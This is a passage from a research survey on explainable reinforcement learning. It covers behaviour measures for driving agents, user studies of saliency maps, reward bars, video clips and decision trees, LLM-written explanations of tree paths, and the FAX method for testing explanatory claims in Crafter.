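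where π(brake hard | s) is the probability that the policy brakes hard in state s. The table applies it to two hypothetical policies.

| State | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 60 metres ahead, closing at 2 metres per second | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Car 40 metres ahead, closing at 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Car 35 metres ahead, closing at 5 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Cyclist 40 metres ahead, closing at 3 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
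| Average, m(π) | 0.40 | 0.01 |

A measure can also express a comparison. The second and fourth states differ only in whether a car or a cyclist is ahead. Policy A's probability of braking hard is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 higher for the cyclist than for the car, while policy B's is the same for both. An investigator can then ask what in policy A's inputs or training caused this difference.

These measures leave out consequences. Hard braking counts the same whether the road behind is empty or another car then hits the agent. Rachum and colleagues left consequences out so that they could calculate each measure from the policy's probabilities alone, without running the simulator or adding its randomness. They can also calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the measure. The formal definition also covers the expected number of collisions, since that assigns a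 number to each policy, but estimating it would require running the simulator.

Choosing the states is difficult. A policy that always stays 80 metres behind other vehicles would never reach the four states in the table. Its actions there could be arbitrary, so it might score 0.40 even though it never brakes hard on the road. Rachum and colleagues point out this problem and two others. Policies may show the same behaviour at different moments, for example if one starts overtaking from 10 metres behind and another from 20, and a behaviour like overtaking takes several different actions in sequence.

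They describe how three existing methods could explain a measure once someone has defined it. The first would identify the training experiences that increased hard braking, though only within a single round of training. The second would use Shapley values to divide the measure among the inputs, such as the distance to a cyclist. The third would search for the smallest change to the policy that lowers the measure to a chosen level, for example from 0.40 to 0.05. It would then examine the states where the new policy acts differently.

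Rachum and colleagues propose a problem for others to solve and do not implement or test any of these methods. They provide a highway simulator and an example measure based on six hand-picked states in which the agent turned or accelerated and crashed two steps later. They tracked this measure while an agent trained. Crashes became more common late in training. Rachum and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because the agent gained more from extra speed than it lost from collisions. They reached this explanation by examining the parts of the reward, not by using a method for explaining behaviour.

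Investigators could already use behaviour measures to help check surrogate trees, by calculating the same measure for the agent and for the tree that imitates it. If policy A scores 0.40 for unnecessary hard braking and its tree scores 0, the tree cannot explain that behaviour, even if its overall fidelity is high.

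## Do these explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

An explanation can closely match an agent's actions and still be useless to its reader, so researchers also test whether explanations help people predict what the agent will do. Saliency maps have shown no clear advantage in these tests. In one small study, sentences that a language model wrote from a decision tree helped people much more, although participants could not tell which sentences contained false claims.

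### How a prediction test works

The researcher shows one group the agent's play with an explanation and another group the play alone. Both groups then predict the agent's actions in other states, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. Alternatively, each person can predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. This needs fewer participants, but the second predictions may be better just because people have had longer to think.

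When people are tested on predicting an agent's behaviour, the explanation must not give away the answer. If it begins "The car brakes because", the reader can copy the word "brakes". One solution is to explain one situation and test people on another. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed a task, with an explanation of the conditions the team had not met. They then predicted the team's behaviour on a second map. Their predictions were more accurate than with explanations from an older method that describes each agent separately.

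*CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants to choose an agent's plan in a strategy game from eight options, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units, rather than predict its next action. The control group could look back at earlier states of the game. The other group received a causal model of the current situation but could not look back, so the difference between the groups reflects both the benefit of the model and the disadvantage of losing the history.

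Another difficulty is that people already know something about the task. Suppose the driving agent does what any careful driver would do in eight of ten test states. A person can get those eight right without the explanation. If the explanation helps with one of the other two, overall accuracy rises only from 80% to 90%, although accuracy on those two states rises from 0% to 50%. A false explanation that describes ordinary careful driving would leave the overall score at 80%.

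*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps shading whole objects in Pac-Man helped people predict the agent's moves no better than plain screenshots did. The agent did not know the rules, but its choices may often have matched those of a human player, making them predictable without a map. The paper suggests identifying the situations in which people can already predict the agent's move from a screenshot and testing the maps on the rest.

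Ratings of trust or satisfaction cannot replace a prediction test. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to work out which goal a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. The task used goals rather than single moves because agents learn to maximise reward over a whole episode. Participants' average confidence correlated only very weakly with their accuracy, so asking them how well they understood the agent would have been a poor way to measure their understanding.

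### Saliency maps, reward bars and video clips

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course. At each turn of a simple strategy game, the agent had to attack one of the four quarters of a map. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, "reward bars", or both.

Reward bars show how much each type of reward contributes to an action's Q-value. An attack with a Q-value of 120, for example, might combine 180 for damage to enemy forts with −60 for expected damage to friendly towns. The agent in the study had six reward types, each with its own network.

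At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and their group's explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and there was no evidence that any group improved over the session. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) reviewed this study and another action-prediction study, and reported that neither found a clear advantage for saliency maps.

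The explanations did help people describe the agent. At the end, participants wrote how they thought it made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. The group with both kinds of explanation scored higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005; if the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 studies). Seeing reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

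Part of the benefit of reward bars may come from how participants were marked. One of the four basic ideas that earned marks was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the bars display predicted scores. But eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, also noticed a flaw that the agent's choices did not reveal. The agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. An explanation can therefore teach people something true about an agent without helping them predict its next move.

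Huber and colleagues studied saliency maps together with video clips of an agent acting in several situations. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for the normal score, one only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 online participants watched five short clips of each agent. Some participants saw random moments of play, while others saw moments where the best action had a much higher Q-value than the second best, which is similar to VIPER's weighting. About half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the game.

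Participants tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, earning points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents should play for them, a task in which random guessing would be right half the time. The satisfaction ratings in the table, from 1 to 5, are for the object task.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Satisfaction | Better agent chosen |
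|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 3.17 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 3.12 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 3.63 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 3.52 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps, which made no significant difference to any score. The maps' largest apparent benefit was the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.06). People who saw the maps with clips of important moments also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09).

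The study shows that good clips help people compare agents, but neither task tested whether clips help people predict an agent's next action. Huber and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did predict actions from clips. People did better when the method for choosing clips matched how they generalised from examples.

The results also show why researchers should measure performance and satisfaction separately. Showing important moments significantly raised the share of correct choices between agents, from 54% to 70%, but did not significantly raise participants' satisfaction with the videos for that task.

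### What carries over to attention maps

None of these experiments tested attention weights as a separate kind of explanation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with attention units, such as Mott and colleagues' Atari agent, as having built-in saliency. Attention maps and saliency maps also look alike to a viewer, since both are pictures with bright areas. Anderson and colleagues told participants that their saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is how many people would read an attention map.

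People probably have some of the same difficulties reading attention weights as they had reading saliency maps. In pilot studies, Huber and colleagues found that some people thought an agent was good when its map highlighted many areas, because it seemed to consider more information, although that agent had not yet learned what was important. In the main study, fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the maps. A viewer also has to work out how a highlighted region affects a long series of decisions, which is harder than recognising the object that made a classifier label a picture "dog".

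The accuracy of these maps is not evidence that maps of attention weights are accurate, because researchers compute the two differently. Anderson and colleagues altered objects in the game and measured how much the agent's predicted rewards changed, so a bright object had a measured effect on those predictions. Attention weights don't measure effects, as the example with two vehicles showed. If people struggle to predict an agent from a map of measured effects, we have little reason to expect attention weights to help them more. An experiment could test this by showing people both kinds of map for the same agent and comparing their predictions.

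### Reading a tree

A decision tree should make an agent's actions easier to predict because a reader can follow it to a single action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) compared a tree, a rule list and a neural network as aids to human decision-making. A rule list is a tree in which passing a test leads straight to an action, so a person can read it from top to bottom. Participants rated the tree and the rule list as more helpful than the network and used them more efficiently (p < 0.001 for both).

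Few people could work out a neural network's action by hand, so a network is a weak baseline. The result shows that trees are easier to use than networks, but not how large a tree can grow before people start to make mistakes.

The trees in this study were also the policies themselves, not surrogates. During training, each test is oblique, with a weight for every input, and blends the two branches instead of choosing one. Afterwards, Silva and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. For example, the test "2 × gap − 0.5 × closing speed is above 60" would become "gap is above 30". With a gap of 31 and a closing speed of 10, the original test fails because the sum is 57, but the simplified test passes. A person who reads the simplified tree can therefore predict the agent exactly only if that tree controls it.

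A reader who uses a surrogate tree to predict an agent can be wrong because they misread the tree or because the tree differs from the agent. Suppose the tree matches the agent in 78% of states, and the reader follows the tree correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it matches the agent. The reader will correctly predict the agent in about 0.78 × 0.95 = 74% of states, plus a few where a misreading happens to give the agent's action. A study that asked people only for the tree's action would report 95% accuracy.

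### Turning a tree's path into sentences

Even one path can be too long to read comfortably. An example in Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, contains 32 conditions. Their method has a language model condense such a path into a short explanation:

1. Fit a tree to the agent's actions with DAgger.
2. Follow the tree from the current state to an action, and write each test on the path as a sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
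3. Give the language model these sentences, the action, a description of the task and three sample explanations, and ask it to explain the action.

The main test was a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues the victims underneath.

The method produces an explanation only if the tree chooses the action the agent took. This filters out the tree's most obvious errors but leaves some actions unexplained. The trees were 83% to 100% accurate in the rescue task, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent must find a particular object. A BabyAI user would therefore get no explanation in about a quarter of states, possibly including those where the agent's behaviour is most puzzling.

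The filter can't detect a tree that chooses the right action by testing the wrong input. The earlier tree, for example, tests only the brake lights of the car ahead. If those lights are on when the network brakes because the gap is closing, the tree brakes too, so the state passes the filter. The path then contains the sentence "the brake lights ahead are on". The prompt describes features on the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action", so the language model will probably write that the car braked because of the lights, even though the network was responding to the closing gap.

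The language model can also add mistakes. The path with 32 conditions includes rubble in two rooms but doesn't show which room the engineer is heading for. The sample explanation, which a human expert wrote, names the nearer room. This is a sensible guess, but a reader could easily think it came from the tree.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on agents with hand-written rules, so they knew each agent's real strategy. A "rescue" agent dealt with rubble and victims as soon as it found them, a "search" agent explored every room first, and a "fixed" agent followed a set route and ignored everything else. The language model GPT-4 explained an action and then used its explanation to predict the next one. The table compares explanations from tree paths with explanations from recorded examples of the agent's states and actions. In the ambiguous states, searching and rescuing lead to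 the same action now but different actions next.

| Agent and states | Strategy identified: path | Strategy identified: recordings | Next action predicted: path | Next action predicted: recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 90% | 5% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Rescue, about to reach its goal | 100% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 40% | 65% |

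Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was trying to rescue people. That assumption worked for the rescue agent but failed for the search agent. The path did worse in the third row because it covers only the tests behind the current action. Once the agent has reached its goal, those tests give little information about what it will do next.

The last row shows that correct predictions do not prove that an explanation is right. GPT-4 noticed from the recordings that the agent kept moving north and south, which was enough to predict 65% of its moves, but it identified the strategy behind them in only 5% of cases.

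GPT-4 invented fewer facts when it had the path. It sometimes invented more with recordings than with neither recordings nor the path, apparently because its answers were more cautious when it had no data about the agent. How much GPT-4 invented did not correlate significantly with how well it predicted the next action.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 29 people, mostly university students. Each participant watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Participants predicted correctly more often with explanations based on the path than with no explanation, explanations based on recordings, or the unedited list of conditions. The odds ratios were about 4, 14 and 18, though the main text and the appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison. From a starting accuracy of 50%, an odds ratio of 4 would mean 80% accuracy, and one of 18 would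 mean 95%. Participants did about as well with a human expert's explanations, but the study was too small to establish that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

These effects are large, but the test was fairly easy. Participants had to predict the next move according to the explanation, and if the text names the room the engineer is heading for, the next move is usually a step towards it. The experiment shows that people can use such a text in the situation it describes, but it didn't test whether they could predict what the agent would do in other situations.

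Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They predicted much better with path-based explanations than with those based on recordings, but showed no significant preference for the path-based ones. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation even though they had noticed it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also could not spot invented facts, since the statements they marked as false had no significant relation to the statements that were false.

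### Checking an explanation against the agent in Crafter

If readers can't detect false claims, the system that writes the explanation has to test its claims first. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduced FAX, a method that tests claims by running the agent. A language model drafts an explanation with the help of other explanation tools and lists its claims. For each doubtful claim, the model plans up to three tests, such as editing the state and checking whether the agent's action changes as the claim implies. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. In the driving example, FAX could switch off the brake lights, find that the network still brakes, and delete the sentence about the lights.

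The researchers tested FAX in Crafter, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three networks with different rewards. One sought diamonds, one collected as many items as possible, and one avoided attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about particular states, such as why an agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, or whether it would change its plan if it knew where to find a diamond.

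To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each consists of a change to the state and the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. A program makes the change, runs the agent and compares its action with the predicted one. The score is the share of correct predictions, so it depends on what the agent does and not on whether the explanation sounds convincing. Language models also rate how informative and fluent each explanation is, from 0 to 1.

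| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no testing | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Giving the language model explanation tools barely improved its predictions, and asking it to review its own draft didn't help either. Testing the claims more than doubled the score. When the researchers rescored FAX and the general review from identical drafts, FAX did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The ratings would not have shown this difference, because the untested explanations seemed just as informative and slightly more fluent.

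Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The score also favours explanations that make a few simple claims, because the predictions come from the explanation itself. FAX may have a further advantage because it has already edited the same state and can report the results, so the language model that writes the predictions could reuse those edits. Kim and colleagues gave copied edits less weight in a separate experiment on medical, credit and criminal records, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter. No people took part, so it is unknown whether FAX would help a human reader.

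The experiment on records shows how general knowledge can be mistaken for a faithful explanation. A language model with no access to the classifiers it was explaining scored 0.74, the highest of any method. Random explanations would score about 0.5. The model could draw on general knowledge, such as the link between high blood glucose and diabetes. The researchers then removed the most important input from each classifier and retrained it. The language model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables and 0.68 in its text, while FAX's score rose from 0.70 to 0.71.

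Researchers could run the same check on people by training a driving agent with a habit that nobody would expect, such as braking for parked cars, and showing an explanation of the agent to people who have never seen it drive. Anyone who then predicted the habit would almost certainly have learned it from the explanation.
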